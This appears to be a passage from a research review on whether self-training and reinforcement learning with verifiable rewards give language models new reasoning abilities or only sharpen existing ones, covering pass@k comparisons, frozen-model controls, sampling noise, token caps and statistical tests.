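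Researchers should also measure the judge's accuracy throughout training, on the model's current answers. A judge that did well on the untrained model's answers may do badly on the trained model's. Marking 200 answers by hand each time, at the start, middle and end of training, would estimate an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall like the one from 0.80 to 0.48. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. For majority voting, the share of rewarded answers that are right is more useful than the overall accuracy of the rewards, which can stay high even if that share falls, because most answers correctly earn 0.

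Some groups add an outside check to the training loop, and even a small amount of checking can help a lot. In one study that the review covers, the majority answer earned a reward only if a proof checker confirmed it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, three models did about as well this way as with training on correct answers; one scored 35.40% with the checker and 35.56% with correct answers. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. These are good methods, but a model that improves with the help of a proof checker has not improved entirely on its own. The fair comparison is with a model that got the same amount of outside information some other way.

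## New ability or better use of an old one

An exact checker can confirm that a trained model gives more right answers, but not that it has gained an ability. The improvement may be sharpening, in which training makes a correct answer more likely when the base model already gave it occasionally. Sharpening is elicitation measured on individual problems. Papers that claim new reasoning skills are claiming expansion, in which the trained model solves problems that the base model practically never solved.

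### Why pass@1 can't separate them

A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). If training raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to 60%, the model can look as if it has gained a new skill, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

Averaging over a test also hides whether training added a new ability or improved the use of an old one. For example, on a test of ten problems, base model A might solve each problem 10% of the time, while base model B always solves one problem and never the other nine. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. If training raises both to 60%, A has only become more consistent, while B has learned to solve problems it never solved before. Measuring pass@128 before training would have distinguished them, since it is nearly 100% for A and 10% for B.

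Researchers compare the base and trained models at large k, where k is the number of answers sampled per problem. If the trained model leads at k = 1 and the base model catches up as k grows, most of the gain was sharpening, meaning that training made the model more likely to give correct answers the base model could already produce.

### What "unreachable" means

A language model could in principle produce any answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, though not within any realistic number of samples. "Unreachable" can therefore only mean that a stated number of samples contained no correct solution.

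A run of failures puts an upper limit on the true success rate. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% limit:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

This gives the 2.3% limit mentioned earlier for 128 failures, and about 0.3% for 1,024.

Xu and colleagues write "base-unreached at k" instead of "unsolvable" for this reason, and their own data show why the wording matters. In one set of 128 samples per problem, Qwen3-8B failed to reach 25 of 60 recent AIME problems. When they pooled 1,408 samples per problem, only ten were left. (Mao and colleagues use "reachability" for something else, which is how far further training could take a model.)

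A model given many tries at a problem can get it right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model whose answers vary widely may get more problems right this way than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's correct answers came from sound reasoning by reading its solutions to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could guess without working, they found sound solutions for five of the six problems they could judge. Most of the base model's correct answers seem to come from sound reasoning, though the AIME sample is tiny.

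### The case for sharpening

A loop with no outside feedback shouldn't be able to create information, so it is odd that such loops improve anything. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains by a gap between judging and producing. A model can easily calculate how probable it finds a given answer. Finding its most probable answer among all possible texts is, in the worst case, computationally intractable. Training can narrow the gap by teaching the model to produce directly what it would have rated highly. They define a sharpened model as one whose answer to a question x is approximately

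the answer y with the highest r(y | x),

where r is a score that comes from the base model alone, such as the log-probability it gives to the answer.

They first tested the idea without training, by sampling 50 answers, keeping the one the model scored highest, and comparing it with greedy decoding. This often raised accuracy across seven models and six tasks. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then transferred some of the benefit to the model itself. The theory requires the model to be more certain of correct answers than of wrong ones, which isn't always true, since majority votes sometimes settle on a wrong answer.

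Their definition of sharpening is also broader than the one based on sampling. A long solution can be a model's single most probable one and still be so improbable that 1,024 samples would miss it. Training the model to produce that solution would count as sharpening under their definition but as expansion in a pass@k comparison. They also prove that filtering a model's own samples and fine-tuning on them requires a base model that already gives good answers enough probability, while methods that explore during training can avoid this requirement. The theory limits the information in the loop, but it allows a trained model to exceed the base model's pass@1024.

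To test directly for a ceiling, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both got the same prompt and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The trained models scored higher with one sampled answer per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at large k on every benchmark. On MinervaMath, a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

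In their most detailed run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and held out another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
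| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@256 on the held-out problems fell by 5.2 points, a net loss of about 43 problems. After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. Much of the later improvement was therefore probably specific to the training problems.

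The base model's score of 34.5% on MATH-500 is about half its score when Wu and colleagues removed the chat template, so much of the 42-point rise probably comes from fixing a formatting problem. The low score strengthens the comparison at large k, because the base model overtook its trained versions even with a prompt that it often failed to follow. MATH-500 is also a poor test for new abilities, because the base model solved 96.2% of its problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 19 on which a trained model could show one.

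Pass@256 could stay flat or fall even if the trained model solved some new problems, because it could lose others. Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

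They also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, because the base model assigned it a low perplexity. They tested this on only two problems, so this test adds little to the evidence from the counts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) asks the same question about a smaller model. It identifies 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far out of its reach before reinforcement learning.

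Self-training without reinforcement learning gives a similar result. When Xu and colleagues audited such methods, every problem that became reliably solved was one the base model had already reached. Only nine of those problems could have shown otherwise, because most of the test problems were chosen for being ones the base model could solve about half the time. The training was also short, and Xu and colleagues don't rule out that longer self-training could expand a model's reach.

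### The case for new ability

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, counters that these experiments stopped too early. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

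In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested the models that came out of that work on a benchmark where every solved problem counts as expansion. They started with 53,682 mathematics problems from two collections used for training, then removed those with awkward answer formats and those that a 7B reasoning model could solve in 16 attempts. From a random portion of the rest, they kept only problems whose listed answer a much stronger model could reproduce. Finally, they sampled a range of open models 1,024 times on each remaining problem. This gave 181 problems that at least one model never solved, and a separate list of the problems each base model had failed.

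The problems aren't exceptionally hard for people. GPT-5 rated their median difficulty 4 out of 10. Part of the work went into grading, because a parser that reads only one of two boxed answers or misses a correction can make a solved problem look unsolved.

The measure that the benchmark uses is

expansion rate = (problems the trained model reaches in k samples and the base model did not) / (all problems in the test).

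Each model is tested only on problems its base model never solved, so the rate is the share of those problems that the trained model solves at least once. On an ordinary test, the result depends on the denominator. If a base model never solves 20 of 500 problems and the trained model solves five of those 20, this formula divides by all 500 and gives 1%. Xu and colleagues divide by only the 20 and would report 25%.

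| Trained model | Starting model | Problems the starting model never solved | Solved after training | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| Prolonged training, version 1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| Prolonged training, version 2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |

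Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider the results for the 1.5B models modest, and the extra training between the two prolonged versions added only two solved problems. They suggest that Skywork-OR1 did better because its training encouraged more varied answers.

Liu and colleagues claimed only that some problems become reachable, and 11 of 115 is consistent with that claim but only weakly supports it. An untrained model tested twice scores above zero on this statistic, and all the answers are whole numbers, which a model can guess by luck. The trained models may also have seen some of these problems, with their answers, during reinforcement learning. These effects would all inflate the rates, so the true expansion in the 1.5B models could be very small.

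### A task where every step can be checked

The strongest evidence for expansion comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b", so they knew exactly what it had seen. In reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to reduce it to a single symbol within 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if it used the right format and ended on the right symbol.

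The problems came in five levels. At level 1, the shortest solution using the original rules just fits in 256 tokens. Each higher level needs one more step than the level below, so solutions using those rules don't fit from level 2 up. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test added levels 4 and 5.

The base model solved 62.5% of level 1 problems within 1,024 attempts, 18.75% at level 2, 6.25% at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

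The researchers could see how the model had improved because a program could check every step. The model had learned to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps. Early in reinforcement learning, the model mostly got better at the original rules. Combined steps began to increase at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500.

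A second method, rejection fine-tuning, trained only on the model's successful answers, as STaR does. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. Both methods tried plenty of shortcuts, but with rejection fine-tuning most were invalid. A lucky answer can contain an invalid step and still end on the right symbol, and fine-tuning copies the whole answer. GRPO also uses the failures. For a given type of step, its push is proportional to

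(share of successful answers containing the step) − (share of failed answers containing the step).

If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, its rate is lower among successes (0.50) than among failures (0.75), so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on successes, so the model would learn the shortcut from the two that contain it.

The result also appears outside toy models. After GRPO training to simplify Boolean circuits, Qwen3-4B could produce within 16 attempts valid shortened solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. It also applied the shortcuts to new variables and to one pattern that the training had never required.

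The result is more than sharpening, because the combined steps were valid, reusable and absent from pretraining, and they let the model solve problems at levels it hadn't trained on. A sceptic could fairly say that the base model knew every rule and lacked only room to write out the steps. With a limit of 512 tokens, some of the "unreachable" problems might have been reachable.

### Where the two sides part

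| | Test problems | Training examined | Attempts by the base model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Standard mathematics, code and visual tests | 450 steps in the most detailed run | Up to 1,024 | Base model ahead at large k |
| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | 29 GSM8K problems that training fixed | Short reinforcement learning | 64 | Base model had reached all 29 |
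| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | 99 to 115 problems that the starting model never solved | Published models, two with prolonged training | 1,024 | 5% to 21% newly reached |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Generated puzzles too long for the known method | More than 12,500 iterations | 1,024 | Hard problems reliably solved in 16 attempts |

The two sides mostly examined different conditions. If Abdulsalam and colleagues had stopped after 450 iterations, they would have seen a model getting better at rules it already knew, which is close to what Yue and colleagues found. Training steps on a small model and a 7B model aren't equivalent, so this doesn't show that a longer run would have changed the result for Qwen2.5-7B. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained at larger scale would eventually surpass the base model. Sampling 32 answers per question in training instead of eight helped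 a little, but the base model still did better at large k.

A gain from longer training doesn't by itself show that a model has a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a marking rule that ignored format, and describes this as a modest genuine gain in reasoning. The result is evidence against format repair, but it could still be sharpening, because an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a new ability from better use of an old one.

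The choice of problems matters at least as much. A test can't show new ability if the base model can already solve nearly every problem in it, as with MATH-500. If every sample fails on a question, the model can learn to solve it only through what it learns on other questions. The rewriting puzzles included both easy problems, which gave the model rewards to learn from, and harder ones that it could solve by extending the same skills.

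Whether a gain on a problem is labeled expansion or sharpening can depend on the sampling budget. A base model with a 0.1% success rate will usually fail 64 times in a row but will probably succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the problem easy, a researcher will probably call the gain expansion after 64 base-model attempts and sharpening after 1,024.

### When a loop stops producing anything new

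Comparing pass@k takes hundreds of samples per problem and a set of correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a cheaper signal for loops in which a model writes its own questions and answers. After each round they fit a small language model to that round's text, then measure how badly it predicts the text of the next round:

gain in round t = average prediction loss on round t − average prediction loss on round t − 1,

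with both losses taken from the small model fitted to round t − 1. They call this "learnable information gain". If the new round looks just like the old one, the gain is zero. They recommend stopping when it stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

They ran one such loop on Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 held-out problems. The gain reached zero at round 3.

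| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Average number of distinct correct solutions per problem, in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Across the six methods tested, the signal fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best checkpoint that could be chosen using the test answers.

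This makes it a useful stopping rule, but it measures how new the text is, not whether the model can solve new problems. A round of new but meaningless text would score highly. With a perfectly fitted small model, the gain equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy. If the new text is different but less varied, these two terms can cancel, so the gain can be zero even though the text changed.

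Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop can't increase the information its weights carry about a target ability. The proof assumes that no signal comes from outside, so it covers majority voting and self-grading but not STaR, RLVR or the loop in the table, which all check answers against correct ones. An information limit also doesn't rule out better performance. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic already has all the information needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers, but still gets better at it with practice. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction when they call self-improvement computational rather than statistical.

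### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Going from 1% to 60% is a large improvement for anyone who uses the model. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, a user needs 299 attempts at the lower rate and four at the higher one. The user also has to recognise the correct answer. Software tests or a proof checker can identify it among 299 attempts, but most questions have no such check. Majority voting will usually select an answer that the model gives 60% of the time and almost never one that it gives 1% of the time.

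Sharpening can become expansion on longer tasks. Suppose a task has four steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 1,024 samples would contain a success only about 10% of the time. If training raises each step to 80%, the model completes the task 41% of the time. Training has put the whole task within reach by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to measure ability on individual steps or on whole problems.

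The distinction doesn't affect which model to choose for answering each question once, but it matters when the alternative to training is to sample the base model more and check the results. A model that training has only sharpened then saves computing time but solves no additional problems, and by the figures from Yue and colleagues it may solve slightly fewer.

The distinction also matters for predicting how far a loop can go. If training only sharpens, pass@1 can't rise above the share of problems the base model could already solve. A trained model can still be far below that limit. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts, and the trained model's pass@1 was 28.3% after 450 steps. Sharpening alone could have added another 40 points, but the last 300 steps added only 3.2.

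## What an untrained model appears to gain

Studies that report pass@1, pass@256 or counts of newly solved problems compare measurements taken before and after training. Both measurements contain random error, so they would usually differ even if training had changed nothing. Researchers can calculate part of that error in advance and measure the rest by running the same tests on an untrained model as on a trained one.

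### Sampling error on small tests

When a model answers each of n questions once and gets a fraction p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a model's score is 2.2 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500 and 9.1 points on the 30 questions of an AIME contest. The standard error of the difference between two models tested separately is √2 times as large, or 3.2 and 12.9 points. Two equally good models would therefore differ by more than 25 points on AIME about one time in twenty, and many of the gains that papers report on AIME are far smaller.

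Repeated tests of the same model vary about as much as the formula predicts. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a 70B reasoning model from DeepSeek scored from 30% to 70% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains of several methods over DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model on AIME 2024 fell entirely within that model's own variation across seeds.

Averaging scores over several sampled answers per question reduces the error. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scored one model on AIME 2024 sixteen times, with eight answers per problem each time. The model's pass@1 averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Its pass@8 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, because eight answers to a problem give only one pass@8 result, solved or not. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) sampled 32 answers per problem and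 found a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points in average accuracy on AIME.

Collecting more answers per problem can't remove the error that comes from having only 30 problems. A different set of 30 could give a different score, which matters to a researcher who wants to know how a model does on contest problems in general. *STEPS* (2026) estimated this error by rescoring models on random redraws of the same problems. A GRPO-trained model that averaged 77.1% on AIME 2024 had a 95% interval from 62.7% to 89.4%. On MATH-500, the interval for the same method was 2.4 points wide.

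Comparing two models problem by problem helps because both face the same hard and easy questions. *KACE* (2026), which tests a method that changes a model's input instead of its weights, compared its method with the alternatives on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. It then checked how often randomly flipping the sign of each problem's difference would produce an average difference at least as large. Every margin favoured the new method, but none was conclusive. The test can't give a low p-value unless the methods differ on several problems. If one method wins on five problems and ties on the other 25, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2⁵, or about 0.06.

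Some gains on AIME are clearly larger than this noise. In *TGRL* (2026), a new training method beat GRPO by 3.0 to 6.9 points on AIME over five evaluation seeds, more than the standard deviation of either method's score. The self-distillation study's own method raised the average AIME 2024 score from 33.3% to 45.1%, a gain nearly ten times the standard deviation of its repeated tests. This repetition makes it very likely that the trained model did better on those 30 problems, but it doesn't show that a second training run would do as well.

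### Training the same way twice

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the answers the model samples as it trains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and tested each model with greedy decoding so that any variation came from training. The results varied by about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

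Tests within a single run don't reveal variation between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reward and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The effect was +0.046 in the first run, −0.070 in the second and +0.110 in the third. Each effect was statistically significant on its own, including the negative one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the number of training runs that a claim would need. Its figures match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

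runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and δ is the true gain. With σ at 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs 99. By the same formula, three runs per method are enough only for gains above about 11 points. The 5 points come from one project, and other set-ups are steadier. The self-distillation study reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

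### A control that never trains

Xu and colleagues measured the noise directly in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B with several methods for three rounds of 256 problems each, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The self-training methods were STaR, fine-tuning on the model's own majority answers, and a policy-gradient method that uses the majority vote as a reward, as TTRL does. To check that their tests could detect a real gain, they also used distillation, fine-tuning the model on solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI.

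At each evaluation, the model wrote 128 sampled answers and one greedy answer to every test problem. The frozen control went through the same evaluations.

Xu and colleagues used three test sets to measure both the problems a model loses and those it newly solves. The model already solved almost all of the 200 problems they took from MATH-500, so that set could show losses but few gains. It solved almost none of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, which left room mainly for gains. The third set has 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, so it could show both. They counted a problem as solved if at least half of the 128 answers were right, and as changing status later only if the solve rate crossed the halfway mark by a margin that absorbs most sampling noise.

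### One greedy answer per problem

Many before-and-after comparisons use one greedy answer per problem. Between two such tests on the 200 MATH-500 problems, the untrained model seemed to learn six problems and lose nine. On the set of 1,163 problems, 220 changed status. When both tests used 128 answers per problem, the model seemed to learn none of the MATH-500 problems and lose one.

Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it shouldn't. A server processes many requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on which requests share a batch. Computers round each sum, so a different order can change the last decimal place. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ. In one geometry problem, the model's two answers were identical for 1,523 characters,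 but one went on to reach the correct 180 degrees and the other ended at 120.

The greedy result can move in the opposite direction from the solve rate. On one algebra problem, the greedy answer went from wrong to right while the share of correct sampled answers fell from 13.3% to 2.3%. A calculation based on sampling error would not have detected this mismatch, because it treats greedy decoding as having no sampling error.

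### Newly solved problems without any training

Xu and colleagues also applied the expansion statistic, the share of initially unsolved problems that a model later solves, to the frozen control. In its first evaluation, the untrained Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts at 25 of the 60 AIME problems. The same model solved seven of those 25 in its second evaluation, an expansion rate of 0.280. Majority-vote self-training had a rate of 0.143.

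Each of the seven problems had exactly one correct answer out of 128. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has about a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, so the problem will look newly solved about a quarter of the time. Taking 1,024 samples doesn't remove the effect, because the same thing happens with problems that the model solves once in 1,500 attempts. The expansion rates of 5% to 10% that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for 1.5B models need their own comparison with a frozen model. The 0.280 can't replace that comparison, because it comes from a different model, different problems and fewer samples.

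One of the seven was a probability question with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 in the denominator. The untrained model usually divided by 32,767 and avoided this mistake in only one of 128 answers. After distillation, the model solved the problem in 49 of 128 answers. The expansion statistic counts each case as one newly solved problem.

Requiring at least two correct answers is the obvious fix. It lowers the frozen model's rate to 0 of 25 in a single control comparison, but not in every comparison. Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, because every training run had started by testing it. Comparing each evaluation with every other gave 110 pairs, with an average rate of 0.058 and a range of 0 to 0.136. Majority-vote self-training scored 0.048 on the same statistic, below the average for the untrained model.

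A single measurement of a control is thus also a noisy estimate. The estimated rate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098 depending on which four of the eleven evaluations were used, and it took nine to stay within 0.02 of the value from all eleven. The rate calculated from the pooled data was also too low, at 0.044, because the calculation assumes that the model can never solve a problem it hasn't solved so far.

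A test of whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests had the same weakness. With ten prompts, STaR seemed to lower the refusal rate by ten points. The team then tested the same stored models three times using 50 prompts. For majority-vote self-training, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second change was statistically significant. They conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

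### Answers that run out of room

On the set of 1,163 problems, distillation looked like the most destructive method. The model lost 177 problems and learned 161, and its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.6%. The teacher writes long answers, and the trained model had learned to do the same. After one round, 65.3% of its answers reached the 2,048-token cap, up from 16.5% before training. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 65.5% to 70.2% under STaR.

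The published figures don't fully fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues write that an answer cut off by the cap can't be correct, but the distilled model scored 61.0% in the round even though 65.3% of its answers reached the cap. At least a quarter of all its answers must have reached the cap and still counted as right, perhaps because the model boxed an answer and then kept writing. Truncation therefore explains fewer of the losses than it would if every capped answer were wrong. The 84.5% may also make distillation look better than it is, since the answers that finish tend to be those to easier problems. Xu and colleagues are still right to leave the arm's losses out of the analysis.

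A token cap can also make a self-improvement method look better than it is. *A-RSI* (2026) studied self-improvement without outside data in models that process both images and text. Raising the untrained model's cap from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens increased its accuracy from 52.91% to 54.91%, about half the gain from training at the lower cap. On four of the datasets, the untrained model scored 51.12% with a cap of 16,384 tokens, while a model trained with a method called MM-Zero scored 51.08% with a cap of 4,096. Much of the gain from training apparently came from the model learning to finish within the cap. *A-RSI* recommends reporting how often each model reaches the cap and measuring the gain under at least two caps, with the same caps for the trained and untrained models.

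### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Xu and colleagues replaced the expansion statistic with a separate test for each problem. They pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and used Fisher's exact test to compare those answers with the trained model's 128.

The test starts from the assumption that training had no effect on a problem. The trained model gave one-twelfth of the 1,536 combined answers, so under that assumption any correct answer has a one-in-twelve chance of being one of its answers. If the untrained model never solved the problem and the trained model solved it once, the p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is no evidence of a change. If the trained model solved it twice instead, the p-value is about 0.007.

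Testing 60 problems at the 5% level could give about three false alarms even if nothing had changed. The team therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the share of detections that are false on average. The procedure ranks the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

p-value at rank i ≤ 0.05 × i / 60.

It counts every problem up to that rank as improved.

The limit is looser for a method that improves many problems, which could favour distillation. Holding every problem to the same stricter limit, 0.05/60, reduced distillation's detections among rarely solved problems from 10, 11 and 8 in its three runs to 7, 6 and 7. Self-training had at most two detections under either rule.

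Xu and colleagues checked the test by holding out each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model in turn and treating it as the trained model. The test found no improved problems in any of them. They note that, with only eleven evaluations, the test could still falsely report improvement in up to 24% of such cases.

### Self-training against an outside teacher

In the first comparison, majority voting used about 50 training examples per round, all from the AIME test itself, and distillation used about 247 from other problems. Xu and colleagues then reran the methods on one shared set of problems, with almost the same number of training examples for majority voting and distillation and slightly fewer for STaR.

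The table counts how many problems improved among the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The model never solved ten of them. Entries with three figures give the results of three training runs with different seeds.

| Source of the training signal | Change in AIME accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems improved (of 22) | Never-solved problems among them (of 10) |
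|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Correct answers (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority vote, policy gradient | +1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside teacher | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 3, 4, 2 |
| No training | none | 0 | 0 |

The teacher's worst run improved four times as many rarely solved problems as the best self-training run. The gap between the teacher and majority-vote fine-tuning is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶), and the test can evidently detect gains on hard problems. The teacher's figures are probably too low, because 36% to 46% of the distilled model's answers reached the length cap even when it was 8,192 tokens.

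A method that raises the odds of solving every problem by the same factor would also produce more detections, so the teacher's larger overall gain might explain the gap. Xu and colleagues tested this with a regression. On rarely solved problems, the teacher raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.91 more than its general improvement would predict, with STaR as the reference. STaR's own excess was 1.17, so self-training may also have helped rarely solved problems a little more than common ones, but the teacher's lead remains large.

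The evidence is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. The teacher improved five of them in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). Of the ten rarely solved problems from AIME 2026, which Qwen3 can't have seen in pretraining, the teacher improved six and self-training improved two (p = 0.17). The study therefore supports the claim that short self-training does little for problems a model seldom solves, but not the claim that it never enables a model to solve new ones.

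Xu and colleagues also write that no self-training run got more than one of 128 answers right on any of the ten problems. That conflicts with their results, which list an improved problem among the ten for STaR and for one majority-vote run. One correct answer has a p-value of 0.083, too high to count as a detection, so each of those runs must have had at least two correct answers on its improved problem.

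### Gains that change with the seed

Majority-vote fine-tuning changed AIME accuracy by −1.5 to +3.3 points, depending on the seed. On 175 problems from the larger set, its three runs changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, which average to almost zero. STaR gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points on the same problems.

For each run, the team also divided the number of problems lost by the number learned. For majority voting, the ratios from the three seeds were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so the method would have looked helpful from the first seed alone and harmful from either of the others. Resampling the problems from the first run gave a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.79, which excludes both later results. A study that reported one training run with this kind of interval would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of about three.

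### Problems lost to training

STaR lost 106 of the 1,163 problems, and majority-vote fine-tuning also lost 88 while its average accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Most of these losses were more than small drifts below the halfway mark. In twenty comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate changed by more than 23.4 points, but 58 of the problems lost by STaR and 60 of those lost by majority-vote fine-tuning changed by more than that.

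One problem asks for the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The untrained model solved it in 104 of 128 attempts, but after three rounds of majority-vote training, the model solved it in only eight. In the answer that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the trained model still writes 11000111 correctly but counts six ones instead of five. Voting can no longer correct the error because the wrong count is now the most common answer.

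The team had predicted more losses where the votes were less reliable, but this did not happen. When they trained on the AIME questions themselves, the majority vote was right only 26% to 30% of the time, yet the model had no losses. It had solved only eight AIME problems before training, so few losses were possible. The larger set's problems come from the public MATH training data, so some of the losses there may be due to training disrupting memorized answers.

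### A collapse that the votes didn't show

The policy-gradient method collapsed in all three runs on the AIME set-up, producing answers that repeated the same text until they hit the length limit. The runs saw the same problems in the same order, but one collapsed after one round, another after two and the third after three.

In the run that lasted two rounds, accuracy on AIME rose from 18.3% to 29.5% after the first round, the largest gain by any self-training run in the study. By then, 47.1% of the model's answers were reaching the cap. Its votes for the second round were 85.1% correct, up from 77.9%, and the share of answers agreeing with the majority rose from 0.78 to 0.86. After training on those votes, the model hit the cap in 95.6% of its answers and scored 9.0%, a decline that monitoring only the votes would not have predicted.

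In the run that lasted three rounds, vote accuracy did fall, from 77.0% to 49.8%, so a drop in vote accuracy is a warning sign in some cases. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to their configuration, not to majority voting in general. They didn't try other learning rates, and the same method remained stable on the easier problems, where the model learned 19 and lost nine.

### How far the result reaches

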